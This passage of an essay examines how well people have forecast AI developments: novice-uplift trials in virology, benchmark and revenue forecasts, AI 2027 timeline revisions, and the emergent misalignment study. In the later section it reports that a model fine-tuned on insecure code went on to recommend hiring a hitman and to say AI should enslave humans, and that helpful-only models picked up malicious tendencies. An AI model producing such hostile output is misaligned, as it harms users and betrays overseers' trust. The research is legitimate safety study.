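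The first study contains a more direct hint of this assumption. In another of its scenarios, models enable half of all non-experts to make a living influenza virus. The median expert put the risk of an epidemic in that case at 1.25 percent, which is *less* than the 1.5 percent for a model that matches virologists on a test. Suppose there is a chance *h* that a model with such a score would also give novices that much practical help, and let *r* be the risk, in percent, if it would not. The risk given the score is then

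1.25 × *h* + *r* × (1 − *h*).

As long as *r* is below 1.25, this cannot exceed 1.25, even if a high score guarantees practical help. The difference between the two medians is small and may mean nothing. A model that does well on the test might also help trained biologists, adding a risk that the scenario about non-experts leaves out. But the two figures are hard to reconcile with the view that a model can match the virologists and still be of little use to a beginner, which is roughly what happened in 2025.

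*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) avoids this problem by starting from practical help. Righetti, who later became a senior author of the trial, asks what would follow if a randomized trial found that models enabled another 10 percent of science and engineering graduates to make such a virus, and if models could also help plan an attack. Righetti estimates that the annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker would then rise from 0.15 to 1.0 percent. The median estimates from eleven experts and superforecasters who reviewed the work were 0.1 and 0.6 percent. All these figures are very uncertain, but the calculation shows where practical ability enters, and a high test score alone would not change the estimates.

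The scores may not have carried over because, as Hong and colleagues point out, experts usually write the test questions and fill them with technical terms, whereas a beginner in a laboratory may not know what to ask or be able to tell when an answer is wrong. Novices can sometimes get good answers from models when someone else has written the questions. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), people without expertise took biology tests on a computer, and those with access to models answered over 17 percent of the questions correctly, compared with about 5 percent for those without. The exception was a test with long-form answers, on which the people with models did no better than the others.

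Hong and colleagues also suspect that many participants did not know how to use the models effectively. Forty percent of participants with access to models never uploaded a picture, though doing so might have helped them find out what was going wrong. But participants who used the models more did not do significantly better on the one task where the researchers could check this. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because it is easier to learn a manual skill by watching someone do it. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* makes a similar point with the example of a person who has memorized the driver's manual but may not be able to drive.

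Between the second and eighth weeks of the trial, participants with access to models became less convinced that the models were helping them. Participants without access became more convinced that models would have helped. Like the second group, the forecasters had to imagine the help models would give.

The comparison with the driver's manual suggests that the models knew what to do and the novices could not do it with their hands. That is only part of the story. Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went back to the participants' chats and notebooks and found that the models had often given bad advice. They looked at one task that began with choices a person could make at a computer, before any laboratory work. Of the 60 people with models who got as far as asking for materials, only 29 ended up with a plan that could have worked,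 and 12 of those 29 succeeded. If the others failed because of their plans, the manual part of the task was less of an obstacle than it had seemed. (They might have failed at that too, so 12 out of 29 is a best case.)

This makes the test scores more puzzling, because a model should be good at choosing a plan. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the mid-2025 models performed badly on poorly written prompts, which beginners often write. A high score on well-written questions would not have revealed that weakness.

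### How the forecasters changed their minds

The panelists who forecast the trial best mostly did not have distinctive views about epidemics. Parry and colleagues picked out the 15 people with the best forecasts over 12 questions about the trial, ten of them superforecasters and five biosecurity experts. The group's median estimate of the risk in 2028 was 0.18 percent, against 0.3 percent for the whole panel. That difference is small compared with the spread of the panel's estimates, the middle half of which ran from 0.005 to 1 percent, a 200-fold range.

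Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 forecasters learned the trial's results and answered again. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. The forecasters had also seen one another's predictions by then, so this small change may not be entirely due to the trial.

The forecasters' revision appears too small when compared with the panel's estimates for a hypothetical repeat of the trial in 2026. If 25 percent succeeded with models and 5 percent without, the median estimate of the risk was 0.7 percent. If only 5 percent succeeded with models, it was 0.3 percent. On that scale, going from an expected 27 percent to an actual 5 percent should have cut the estimate by more than half, to about 0.13 percent. The actual reduction was a little over half that large.

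They had good reasons to hold back. A trial of 2025 models is weaker evidence about 2028 than a trial of 2026 models would be. The institute's definition of a human-caused outbreak also includes accidents, such as laboratory leaks, which can happen without a chatbot's help. The 30 people who changed nothing may have thought that most of the danger came from accidents or from trained people, or they may not have worked out how novices' abilities affect the risk. The survey also asked about an intermediate step, whether novices could make a complete virus, and those forecasts fell notably more than the forecasts of an outbreak. So the forecasters as a group connected the trial with novices' abilities, but saw only a loose link between those abilities and an outbreak.

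Most of them also lowered their forecasts for future trials. After seeing the results, the median forecaster expected 7 percent of people with access to models to succeed if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11 percent in 2030. The middle half of the forecasts for 2026 lay between 6 and 7.5 percent, a difference of about one person in a group of 77.

Nobody appears to have published such a repeat yet. The new forecasts may be too low, because they assume that a year of progress in AI makes almost no difference to beginners. In an analysis published in November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues found that the 2026 models no longer make several of the serious mistakes the 2025 models made and cope much better with badly written prompts. They think a new trial could well find a larger effect.

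## One-year forecasts by people who expect rapid progress

Other forecasters assume that a year of progress makes a great deal of difference. At the end of 2024 the AI Digest, a website that explains and demonstrates AI, asked its followers to predict how far models would progress by the end of 2025. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes the survey. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, later worked with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project to compare the predictions with what happened. The AI Futures Project is the forecasting group that wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates programming and then far surpasses people within a year.

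Most of the 421 respondents came through the AI Digest's newsletter and posts on X. Seventy-three percent reported some professional or academic experience in AI, and four in five of those had five years or less. Half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, and 90 percent expected it by 2040. Three quarters saw more than a 10 percent chance that it would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction.

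These dates are much earlier than AI Impacts' 2047, but the two are not directly comparable. Epoch AI repeats AI Impacts' definition, which covers every task, but the question respondents saw covered every *cognitive* task, which leaves out physical tasks such as folding laundry.

### Forecasts and results

Five of the questions were about the best score any model would achieve on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks used to compare models. Another was about the combined annualized revenue (a month's sales times twelve) of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI.

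| | Late 2024 | Median forecast | Result for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine learning problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (faults in real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (professional hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple jobs on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (extremely hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
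| Combined revenue | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

On RE-Bench, 0 is the score of the code a model starts with, and 1 is the score of an engineer's reference solution.

Epoch AI concluded that respondents were mostly right about benchmarks, with Cybench the only exception. That conclusion now looks a little generous, because Epoch AI later corrected the OSWorld result from 66.3 to 72.6 percent, almost 13 points above the forecast. OSWorld's maintainers also changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so the forecast and the result are not for quite the same test. Respondents expected about three quarters of the actual rise on OSWorld, 57 percent of the rise on Cybench and 44 percent of the rise in revenue.

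The near-perfect forecast for FrontierMath was partly luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3 and reported a score of about 24 percent, when no earlier model had scored more than 2 percent. The median forecast was about 30 points too low among people who answered before the announcement and about 10 points too high among those who answered afterwards. Combining the two groups produced the 40 percent forecast.

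Respondents could also give a range that they thought had an 80 percent chance of containing the result. More than 85 percent of the ranges contained the result on RE-Bench, SWE-Bench Verified and OSWorld, compared with 70 percent on Cybench and 58 percent on revenue. All the ranges for a given question are checked against the same result, so these figures are a poor measure of the group's calibration. But the growth in revenue clearly surprised many respondents, even with the uncertainty they had allowed for.

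### The reasons people gave

A few dozen respondents explained their forecasts in writing, and some of their assumptions had little to do with how good models are. Many expected AI companies to avoid publishing high scores on Cybench, a hacking test, because those scores would bring more scrutiny. Someone who expected this could think models were very good at hacking and still forecast a low published score. Others wrote only that the tasks were hard and did not consider how quickly scores had been rising.

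The organizers had also given respondents an outdated best score for Cybench, 35 percent. They didn't know that the US government's AI Safety Institute had measured 45 percent for OpenAI's o1. This explains only part of the error, because adding the 27 points that respondents expected to 45 percent gives 72 percent, still 10 points below the actual score.

A few forecasts for RE-Bench were above 1.82, the average of the estimated maximum scores for its seven tasks. Epoch AI suspects that these respondents had not considered that the score has a maximum. However, the survey's background notes give a maximum of around 2.0 with unlimited time, so a forecast of 1.9 was not necessarily impossible.

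People who expected very high scores on SWE-Bench Verified had good reasons, but their forecasts were too high. They argued that programming suits models trained to reason step by step, that companies work hard to do well on this benchmark, and that scores tend to rise quickly once they reach the middle of the range. Epoch AI agrees with all three arguments and finds it slightly puzzling that the result was not closer to 90 percent.

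Epoch AI checked whether people had misread the revenue question and forecast the whole year's sales, which would be lower than the annualized figure for December. Of 33 written explanations, nine clearly referred to annualized revenue, two clearly referred to the full year, and 22 could have meant either. The starting figure of $4.7 billion was again out of date, because it used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion.

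Many respondents had assumed that revenue would grow two- to threefold in a year. Even tripling the corrected figure gives only $19.2 billion, and revenue actually grew about 4.8-fold. The background notes also included OpenAI's projection of $11.6 billion in sales for 2025. Anyone who trusted that projection and added a few billion for the other two companies would have reached roughly the median forecast, though there is no record of how many people did so.

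Respondents did not underestimate every effect of AI on the world. They expected 2 percent of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, and only about 0.6 percent did. They correctly thought it likely that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of its models' cybersecurity and autonomy risks from "low" to "medium". But they gave only a 30 percent chance that its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks would rise to "high", which Epoch AI counts as having happened. (In May 2025 Binksmith and colleagues had expected to void that question, because OpenAI had rewritten its rating system.)

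### Does a low revenue forecast contradict an early date?

It seems odd to expect machines to surpass people at all cognitive work by 2030 but the three companies to have revenue of only $16 billion at the end of 2025. People earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, much of it for cognitive work. If revenue doubled every year from $16 billion, it would reach about $0.5 trillion at the end of 2030, or $3.9 trillion if it tripled.

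A person can coherently hold both views in at least two ways. They may think that usefulness lags behind ability. The question about 2030 concerned what machines will be able to do, whereas revenue depends on what customers have found a use for, trust and will pay for. Or they may expect most of the progress to come late, as *AI 2027* does. If the decisive change comes when AI takes over AI research, sales in the first year or two need not look unusual.

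The results are evidence against a long lag between better models and higher revenue. Overall, models improved about as much as respondents expected, or somewhat more, but revenue was nearly twice what they expected. Their largest error was therefore probably in how they expected scores to translate into sales. Anyone who defended a low revenue forecast by saying that businesses adopt new technology slowly should now expect faster adoption. It is less clear that they should also expect human-level AI sooner, because their date for it was a forecast about ability.

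Epoch AI quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's remark that models become more impressive at the rate predicted by people who expect very capable AI soon, but more useful only at the rate predicted by people who expect it later. Epoch AI thinks the survey largely supports this, with revenue as a possible counterexample. Revenue is a large exception because it is the survey's most direct measure of whether anyone finds the models useful.

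The respondents may not have separated ability from usefulness as carefully as these arguments require. Binksmith and colleagues found that most of the correlations between answers to different questions were positive, so people who gave a high figure on one question tended to give high figures on others. One would expect this if many people started from a general sense of how fast AI was moving.

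### The same scores with different dates

Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, who co-founded the company Mechanize, have disagreed publicly about when human-level AI will arrive. Lifland's median date was around 2031 at the time, while Erdil has argued that it is decades away. According to Epoch AI, a crucial difference between them is how well they think benchmarks measure progress towards human-level AI. They could disagree about this and still expect scores to rise at the same rate.

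Suppose models need *s* years to master the current benchmarks and another *g* years before they can do all cognitive work. If two people both think *s* is 2, but one thinks *g* is 4 and the other thinks it is 25, their dates for models doing all cognitive work are 21 years apart, but they should make the same forecast for next year's FrontierMath score. The result will help both of them estimate *s* but will give them almost no information about *g*.

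A list of predictions that the forum user jessicata compiled at the end of 2025 includes one by Matthew Barnett, who expected *AI 2027* to look roughly correct until around 2029 but did not expect US economic growth to exceed 15 percent in any year up to then. In the same list, Erdil gives about a 30 percent chance that AI will fully automate remote work within ten years. Erdil notes that current revenue growth would lead to that outcome if it continued without slowing, so surprising revenue figures may matter more to Erdil than any benchmark score.

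Survey respondents who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. On the benchmark questions, the average accuracy score was −0.014 for those with early dates and 0.059 for those with later dates, where higher is better and individual scores ran from about −6 to 2. The difference could easily be due to chance (*P* = 0.39).

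This limits what anyone can conclude from the respondents' success. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* notes that they had a median date of 2030 for human-level AI and were about right on benchmarks, which would "naively" suggest that it is on track for 2030. That inference is naive because people with later dates were about right too, and the same argument would put human-level AI on track for their dates.

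### A panel that expected less

The experts on LEAP, the monthly forecasting panel, were further off on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a benchmark of difficult programming problems. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, from the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), reports their answers to a survey in November and December 2025. The median expert predicted a best score of 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent soon after the survey closed.

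The benchmark's organizers keep changing the problems, and GPT-5.2's score was for the set from the third quarter of 2025. Models may do worse on later sets. An expert who expected the problems to get harder could have predicted a low score without thinking poorly of the models. FRI still considers the 2026 forecast already too low, because the answer will be at least 33 percent under the question's rules.

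The gap is also smaller than it looks. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so each was worth almost 7 points. The experts had therefore forecast about two solved problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five. According to the same reader, the four best earlier models had each solved only one, but together they had solved three different problems, so GPT-5.2 may have solved only two that no model had solved before. A few problems could account for the panel's error for 2026, but its forecast for 2030 is harder to excuse, because a model reached that score about five years early.

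### What the forecasters revised in 2026

The AI Digest's survey for 2026 closed on 25 January, and nobody can score it fully until the year is over. Unlike the 2025 survey, it has a question on *uplift*, which is how much AI speeds up people's work.

Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the first survey, predicted in January 2026 that by December the best model would succeed about half the time at software tasks that take a human expert 24 hours. By early March, a new model had reached about 12 hours, up from about five. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) calls the January forecasts much too conservative, although the uncertainty in the new measurement ran from about 5 to 66 hours.

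The AI Futures Project changed its forecasts several times during the year. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress in 2025 had gone at about 65 percent of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario, and they later raised that estimate to 75 percent. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so useful for programming that a leading company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using it.

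The group had been extrapolating the length of the software tasks that models can complete, but nobody knows what length corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any does. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two measures of usefulness, revenue and the speed-up that AI gives programmers. Kokotajlo's median moved to November 2027. Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030.

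The largest change came in November, when all of them concluded that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. Their main reason was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). After 11 weeks of studying internal data and interviewing staff, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, and guessed that AI caused around 80 percent of the speedup. Eighty percent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI alone would be making progress about 1.7 times as fast. In *AI 2027*, AI doesn't speed up progress that much until about five months later.

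They revised their assumption about how much AI is already speeding up AI research but kept their model of what happens next. From the futures the model had simulated, they selected those in which AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 by November 2026. In half of these, there was a superhuman AI researcher by February 2027. Simpler methods gave later dates, from July 2027 to mid-2028.

In August even Kokotajlo's version of the model gave less than a 4 percent chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November, or odds of about 1 to 24. Someone who accepted those odds should think such a speed-up more likely than not only if they then saw strong evidence for it. That evidence would have to be about 24 times as likely with a speed-up that large as with a smaller one. METR's estimate does not seem that strong, since a true speed-up of 1.5 could easily produce an estimate of 1.7. Lifland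 and colleagues instead think their model was wrong, and they looked for the fault without reaching a firm conclusion. That may be the right response, but it is also a reason not to rely too heavily on the dates the same model now gives.

The 1.7 is uncertain too. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR's figure of 1.9 ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 if it includes other companies' models. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report on the revision, the forecasters acknowledge that outsiders can check the 1.9 against a published curve but have much less evidence for checking the 80 percent.

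Some critics doubt that AI caused most of the acceleration. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread that began in 2024, that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed that year, when the company introduced models trained to reason. The same change might explain why Anthropic's progress doubled in speed a year later. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, suspects that Anthropic also gave its researchers much more computing power for experiments. In one model of AI research, doubling the usual growth rate of that computing power would by itself have made progress 1.24 times as fast.

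Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolations from benchmarks with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. The extrapolated length of task that models can complete with 80 percent reliability is 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, is more sympathetic to the revision but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent. Mowshowitz also thinks many people who changed their minds in November were catching up with evidence they should have acted on months earlier.

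Tadepalli's other objection concerns the disagreement between Lifland and Erdil. METR's evidence is about how fast AI is taking over AI research, but the forecasters also think that AI may beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. For that to happen, an AI that excels at research would have to become excellent at nearly everything else within months. People with long timelines usually reject that step, for example because data from other fields may be slow to collect, and faster research at Anthropic gives them little reason to accept it.

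## Researchers who did not expect narrow training to change a model broadly

Besides forecasting how fast models will improve, researchers have to predict what a particular change will do to a model. A research group trained a model to write computer code with security flaws, and the model then gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. This result surprised many researchers in February 2025.

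### From flawed code to malicious advice

The group found this by accident. Betley, Tan and colleagues, in their slides for *Emergent Misalignment*, call it a coincidental discovery. During an earlier project they had fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on insecure code, asked it whether it was aligned with human values, and got the answer "No". (Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of examples.)

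*Nature* published the full experiment in January 2026 as *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, by Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026). The researchers trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant's reply contains a security flaw and no warning about it. After this training, GPT-4o wrote insecure code more than 80 percent of the time on new coding tasks, as intended. The researchers then asked it ordinary questions. It suggested that a user who was fed up with their husband might hire a hitman, and its philosophical thoughts about AI included the idea that AI should enslave humans. On eight such questions, 20 percent of its answers were *misaligned*, meaning roughly that they were malicious or hostile to people. GPT-4o had given no such answers before the training. The figure for the newer GPT-4.1 was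 about 50 percent. The researchers called the effect *emergent misalignment*.

Two control datasets help narrow down the cause. Models trained on the first, which had coding tasks with sound code, did not become misaligned. The second had the same flawed code, but the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class on computer security, and this mostly removed the effect too. Flawed code is therefore not enough by itself, and it seems to matter that the assistant gives it to someone who doesn't know about the flaw. Betley and colleagues suggest that the model generalizes from the apparent intent behind the code. One referee, in the journal's *Peer Review File*, thought this explanation made the model sound too human, and that a mention of teaching might simply be a strong harmless cue that blocks the wider change.

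The effect also appeared with training data that contained no code. The researchers told a model to be evil and had it continue lists of numbers. They then deleted the instruction and fine-tuned GPT-4o on the lists, in which numbers like 666 and 911 were common. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers, especially when the format of the question resembled the training data. Other groups have since produced the effect by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations for extreme sports.

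### What people had expected

Owain Evans, one of the paper's authors, says in 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning* that the group ran a "little survey". They asked people to predict the result without telling them that it had already happened, and the respondents did not expect it.

Later papers make the survey sound more formal. Turner, Soligo and colleagues, who developed better datasets for producing the effect, write that "a survey of experts" before publication had shown the effect to be highly unexpected. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* calls it a "pre-registered" survey of experts, which would mean that someone recorded the plan or the predictions in advance. None of these descriptions gives the number of participants, the questions, or how unlikely the participants thought the result was.

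The survey's wording matters a lot. If it had asked an open question about what would happen to a model after training on insecure code, hardly anyone would have predicted advice about hitmen, and that would be weak evidence that they thought it unlikely. A low rating from people who had read a description of the actual result would be much stronger evidence. The survey is good evidence for Evans's claim that most researchers were surprised, but it doesn't measure how surprised they were.

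The referees' comments are weaker evidence, because the referees already knew the result. One called the jump from insecure code to hostility towards people "very surprising", since the two seem so different, and took it as a sign that the good behavior of language models is more fragile than people had believed. Another referee at first described the effect as "unexpected" and mainly doubted its importance. In the next round the same referee wrote that it wasn't surprising, because earlier work had found a single direction in models' internal activity that controls whether they refuse harmful requests, so a narrow dataset could plausibly switch off refusals everywhere.

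Betley and colleagues replied that whether a model refuses harmful requests is separate from whether it gives harmful answers to innocent questions. Their argument is stronger because they had compared their model with one fine-tuned to stop refusing. That model complied with harmful requests but did not become broadly misaligned, whereas the models trained on insecure code became broadly misaligned but typically still refused such requests. Someone reasoning from the earlier work would have expected the insecure-code models to stop refusing, not to become broadly misaligned.

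### The assumption behind the surprise

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) opens by saying that people expect fine-tuning on a narrow task to change how a model does that task "and little else".

Most specialists can't have believed literally that narrow training has only narrow effects, because by 2023 researchers had shown that fine-tuning can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests, sometimes even when the training data is harmless. The people who were surprised that training on insecure code had broad effects may have assumed something more limited, for instance that training could weaken a model's good habits but wouldn't give it new bad ones. Or they may have seen insecure code as a sign of incompetence, and so expected training on it to produce a worse programmer and perhaps a generally sloppier assistant, but not one that recommends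 murder. Any of these three assumptions would make the result surprising, so the surprise doesn't show which of them people held.

Some of the surprise may also have come from experience with older models. Betley and colleagues found that the effect of insecure code was nearly absent in weaker models, and Evans suspects that such models don't represent well enough what is wrong with giving a novice flawed code. A researcher who had fine-tuned weaker models for years might have learned, correctly, that training of this kind has few side effects. But in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, new datasets made small models give misaligned answers 40 percent of the time, and the effect appeared even in a model with half a billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

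The assumption is also more accurate when only some of the training data is bad. In their replies to the referees, Betley and colleagues cite a study by Wang and others in which misalignment appeared only when at least 75 percent of the code examples were insecure, though 25 percent bad examples was enough for medical advice.

Evans describes a case in which people seem to have relied on a similar assumption. AI companies train "helpful-only" models, which answer every request, including dangerous ones, so that staff can measure what a model could do without safeguards. Anthropic used such models internally to develop new ones. According to Evans, the helpful-only models turned out to have some malicious tendencies of their own, which nobody had intended or noticed. Using them as neutral tools makes sense only if training a model to comply with bad requests changes only its compliance. People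 acted on this assumption, which is better evidence that they held it than an expression of surprise would be.

None of this clearly conflicts with what researchers say they believe. Many say that models generalize in unpredictable ways. Someone who holds that view can still be astonished by a particular result, just as someone who thinks the weather is unpredictable can be by snow in July.

Another common, more specific view is that a language model learns from its training text to simulate many kinds of character, and that a chatbot's helpful assistant is one of them. Evans explains the result similarly. An assistant who secretly sabotages code but is kind and honest about everything else would be a very odd person, and few such people appear in the training text. A generally malicious assistant fits the same examples and is a more familiar type. This also explains the controls, because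 a person who supplies flawed code for a security class isn't malicious.

Researchers who held this view had a reason to expect training on flawed code to cause at least some other bad behavior. If they were surprised anyway, they probably didn't apply the view when they made their predictions, so their working assumptions would have differed from their stated view. Checking this would require knowing both what each person thought about simulated characters and what they predicted, but the published descriptions of the survey don't connect the two.

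Researchers also still disagree about what causes the effect. Domingues and colleagues describe three rival accounts, which attribute it to a malicious character already latent in the model, to the intent that the data implies, or to properties of the training process. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* partly supports the last account. It finds that models can learn the bad behavior narrowly, but that the general version is more stable and more efficient.

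### People who say they saw it coming

After the result came out, some people said their view had always implied it. One participant in an online discussion described it as training that generalizes in crazy ways, and said it was exactly the kind of thing they would have predicted five years earlier. According to an essay on simulated characters, readers who already think in those terms will probably not be very surprised.

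Claims like these are hard to assess because of *hindsight bias*, the tendency, even among honest people, to overestimate how predictable an outcome was once they know it. In another discussion about how well models' good behavior had carried over to new situations, one participant argued for some time that the evidence changed nothing. They then conceded that it counted against some views from 2022, and said it was hard not to feel that they had held the surviving view all along.

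It also matters whether a person claims to have predicted some broad effect or the particular one that occurred. Someone who expected a broad effect may have given the actual result a lower probability than someone who didn't. Suppose one researcher sees a 90 percent chance that training on insecure code will have some strange, broad effect, and can imagine thirty equally likely effects, one of which is the actual result, a malicious character. That researcher gives the actual result a probability of 0.9 ÷ 30, or 3 percent. A colleague sees only a 10 percent chance of any broad effect, but thinks a malicious character accounts for half of that chance, and so gives the actual result a probability of 5 percent.

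The participant who said they would have predicted this result five years earlier gave three examples of what might have gone wrong: a model that cares about rewarding itself, one devoted to an incomprehensible moral principle, and one obsessed with predicting the next word. Somebody replied that the actual models behave less like an alien mind than like a cartoon villain. That counts against the view that a badly trained model should be inscrutable, but not against the participant's claim, which was only to foresee a general type of failure. The participant also concluded that there will be other surprises and that fixing this one won't prevent them, which may well be right.

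The view that models simulate characters has a stronger claim, because it fits both the kind of misbehavior and the results of the controls. But Evans knows of no theory or argument that predicted the result. One referee mentions a possibly related idea that comes fairly close, the "Waluigi effect", which is named after a Nintendo villain and circulated online in 2023. The idea is that training a model to play a good character makes the opposite character easier to bring out. However, Betley and colleagues also found emergent misalignment in a *base model*, which has not had the training that turns it into a helpful assistant, and the Waluigi effect by itself would not explain that. (They had to put the questions inside a template for a web application, because the base model answered everything with code.) A fair test of all these views would be to write down what each implies about an experiment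 before anyone runs it.

### How misaligned is misaligned?

Such a prediction is also hard to check because people don't agree on how to measure the effect. The 20 percent figure comes from eight questions that Betley and colleagues selected. They also wrote and preregistered 48 others, and a referee pointed out that the rate on these was around 3 percent or less for every model except GPT-4o. The researchers replied that the rates for GPT-4.1 were much higher. They added that the exact figure matters little, because a model that tells a user to kill themselves is a serious problem even if it does so only a few percent of the time.

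Another model judges which answers are misaligned. In *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment*, students fine-tuned a small model on ordinary material such as customer service conversations, finance questions and fantasy stories. The usual judge marked many of the answers as misaligned. The students read them and found that the model trained on fiction had often responded to serious questions by telling stories, and that other answers were just ignorant. When they told the judge what the training data had been and asked it to count only a general change of character, the rates fell, though traces of the effect remained in the models trained on finance and fiction. Jan Betley, the lead author of the *Nature* paper, commented that this sort of error matters more when comparing the effect's strength in different models than when showing that the effect exists.

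Domingues and colleagues tried to fix several of these problems. They tested eight models, each fine-tuned on 13 datasets, using 3,202 test items on eight kinds of bad behavior, such as deception, sycophancy and hostility to humans. They left out items on the same subject as the training data, checked whether the model had merely become less capable, and trained comparison models on good answers to the same prompts. The comparison models showed almost no misalignment. Models that misbehaved at nearly the same overall rate could do so in quite different ways.

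The effect is real, but the 20 percent rate changes with the model and the list of questions. A survey respondent who predicted a rate below 5 percent would have been right on some of these measures and wrong on others. One who predicted no malicious answers at all would have been wrong on all of them.

### How well researchers predict experiments in general

A few studies have tested researchers on more ordinary predictions, and the researchers did not do well on those either. This suggests that the one famous surprise was not just an exception that people remember because it was so strange.

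Wen, Si and colleagues recruited 25 experts in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with text, for *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025). Each expert saw pairs of research ideas from recent papers, such as two methods for getting a model to ignore its safety training, and judged which one had performed better on a set of benchmarks. The 45 pairs covered five topics, with five experts for each topic. About two thirds had published on their topic. The experts spent an average of nine minutes on each pair.

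The majority of the five experts was right on 22 of the 45 pairs (48.9 percent), about what coin-tossing would give. Wen and colleagues also selected the best expert on each topic, and these five people together got 60 percent. But selecting them after seeing the scores inflates their result. If five people guessed at random on a topic's nine pairs, the best of them would on average get a little over six right, which is more than 60 percent. A language model fine-tuned on the results of earlier papers scored 64.4 percent.

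The experts had little shared view that could have been wrong. They agreed with the majority of their group 75 percent of the time, but five people tossing coins would do so about 69 percent of the time, because each person's own vote counts towards the majority. The experts often chose the more mathematically complex idea in pairs where it had lost, which suggests a common assumption that sophistication is a sign that a method works.

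With only 45 pairs, the true accuracy of such experts could easily be 60 percent, though it is unlikely to be 80 percent. Wen and colleagues also describe these pairs as a challenging subset.

In *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*, Park, Mendes and colleagues (2026) asked people to predict models' test scores from descriptions of the tests. The descriptions came from the study's PRECOG collection, which pairs each one with the score researchers reported and leaves out the names of the datasets. Six graduate students and one professor each read 20 descriptions and guessed the model's accuracy on a scale from 0 to 100. They were off by 19.6 points on average. That was only about two points better than guessing the average score every time, which would have given an error of 21.7 points, although nobody could have known that average in advance. OpenAI's GPT-5 was off by 13.6 points.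 Park and colleagues warn that the human sample is small.

The AI Digest's respondents had forecast RE-Bench and SWE-Bench Verified scores much better, but they were predicting a year's progress from a known starting score. The PRECOG forecasters had no earlier score to start from. Predicting the effects of training on insecure code was more like the PRECOG task, since nobody had a series of similar results to extend.

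Researchers seem to be better judges than this in a third study, *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), but it tested only whether they agreed with other researchers. Experienced AI safety researchers compared research proposals, and Baig and colleagues estimate that such researchers agree with the final verdicts on 77 percent of 92 pairs. Claude Fable 5 managed 60 percent. Nobody had to carry out the proposals, so agreement could be just as high if everyone favored the same unsuccessful ideas. The 77 percent also covers only the clearer cases, because the researchers discussed their disagreements before settling on their scores, and Baig and colleagues kept only the verdicts about which people felt strongly. One reader of the *TASTE* summary calculated that people had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and doubted that this was enough for a considered opinion.

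Poor predictions of this kind don't show a conflict with anyone's stated views. Wen and colleagues asked the experts for a choice and a reason, but not a probability, so a wrong answer may have been a confident mistake or a guess. The results also don't include what the experts thought about the predictability of research in general. If an expert had said that good judges can usually tell which ideas will work, and had been 90 percent confident in answers that were right half the time, there would be a problem with both the view and the confidence. But getting half the pairs wrong is consistent with the view that nobody can tell which ideas will work.

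## Evaluators who give language models tests designed for people

Some evaluators use psychological questionnaires written for people to predict how a model will behave in situations they have not tested. *Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reviews studies that gave models tests of personality, values, morality and political opinion. A questionnaire score is useful for prediction only if something connects the answers with the rest of the model's behavior. In people, that connection is human psychology, but it is common to say that models do not think like people.

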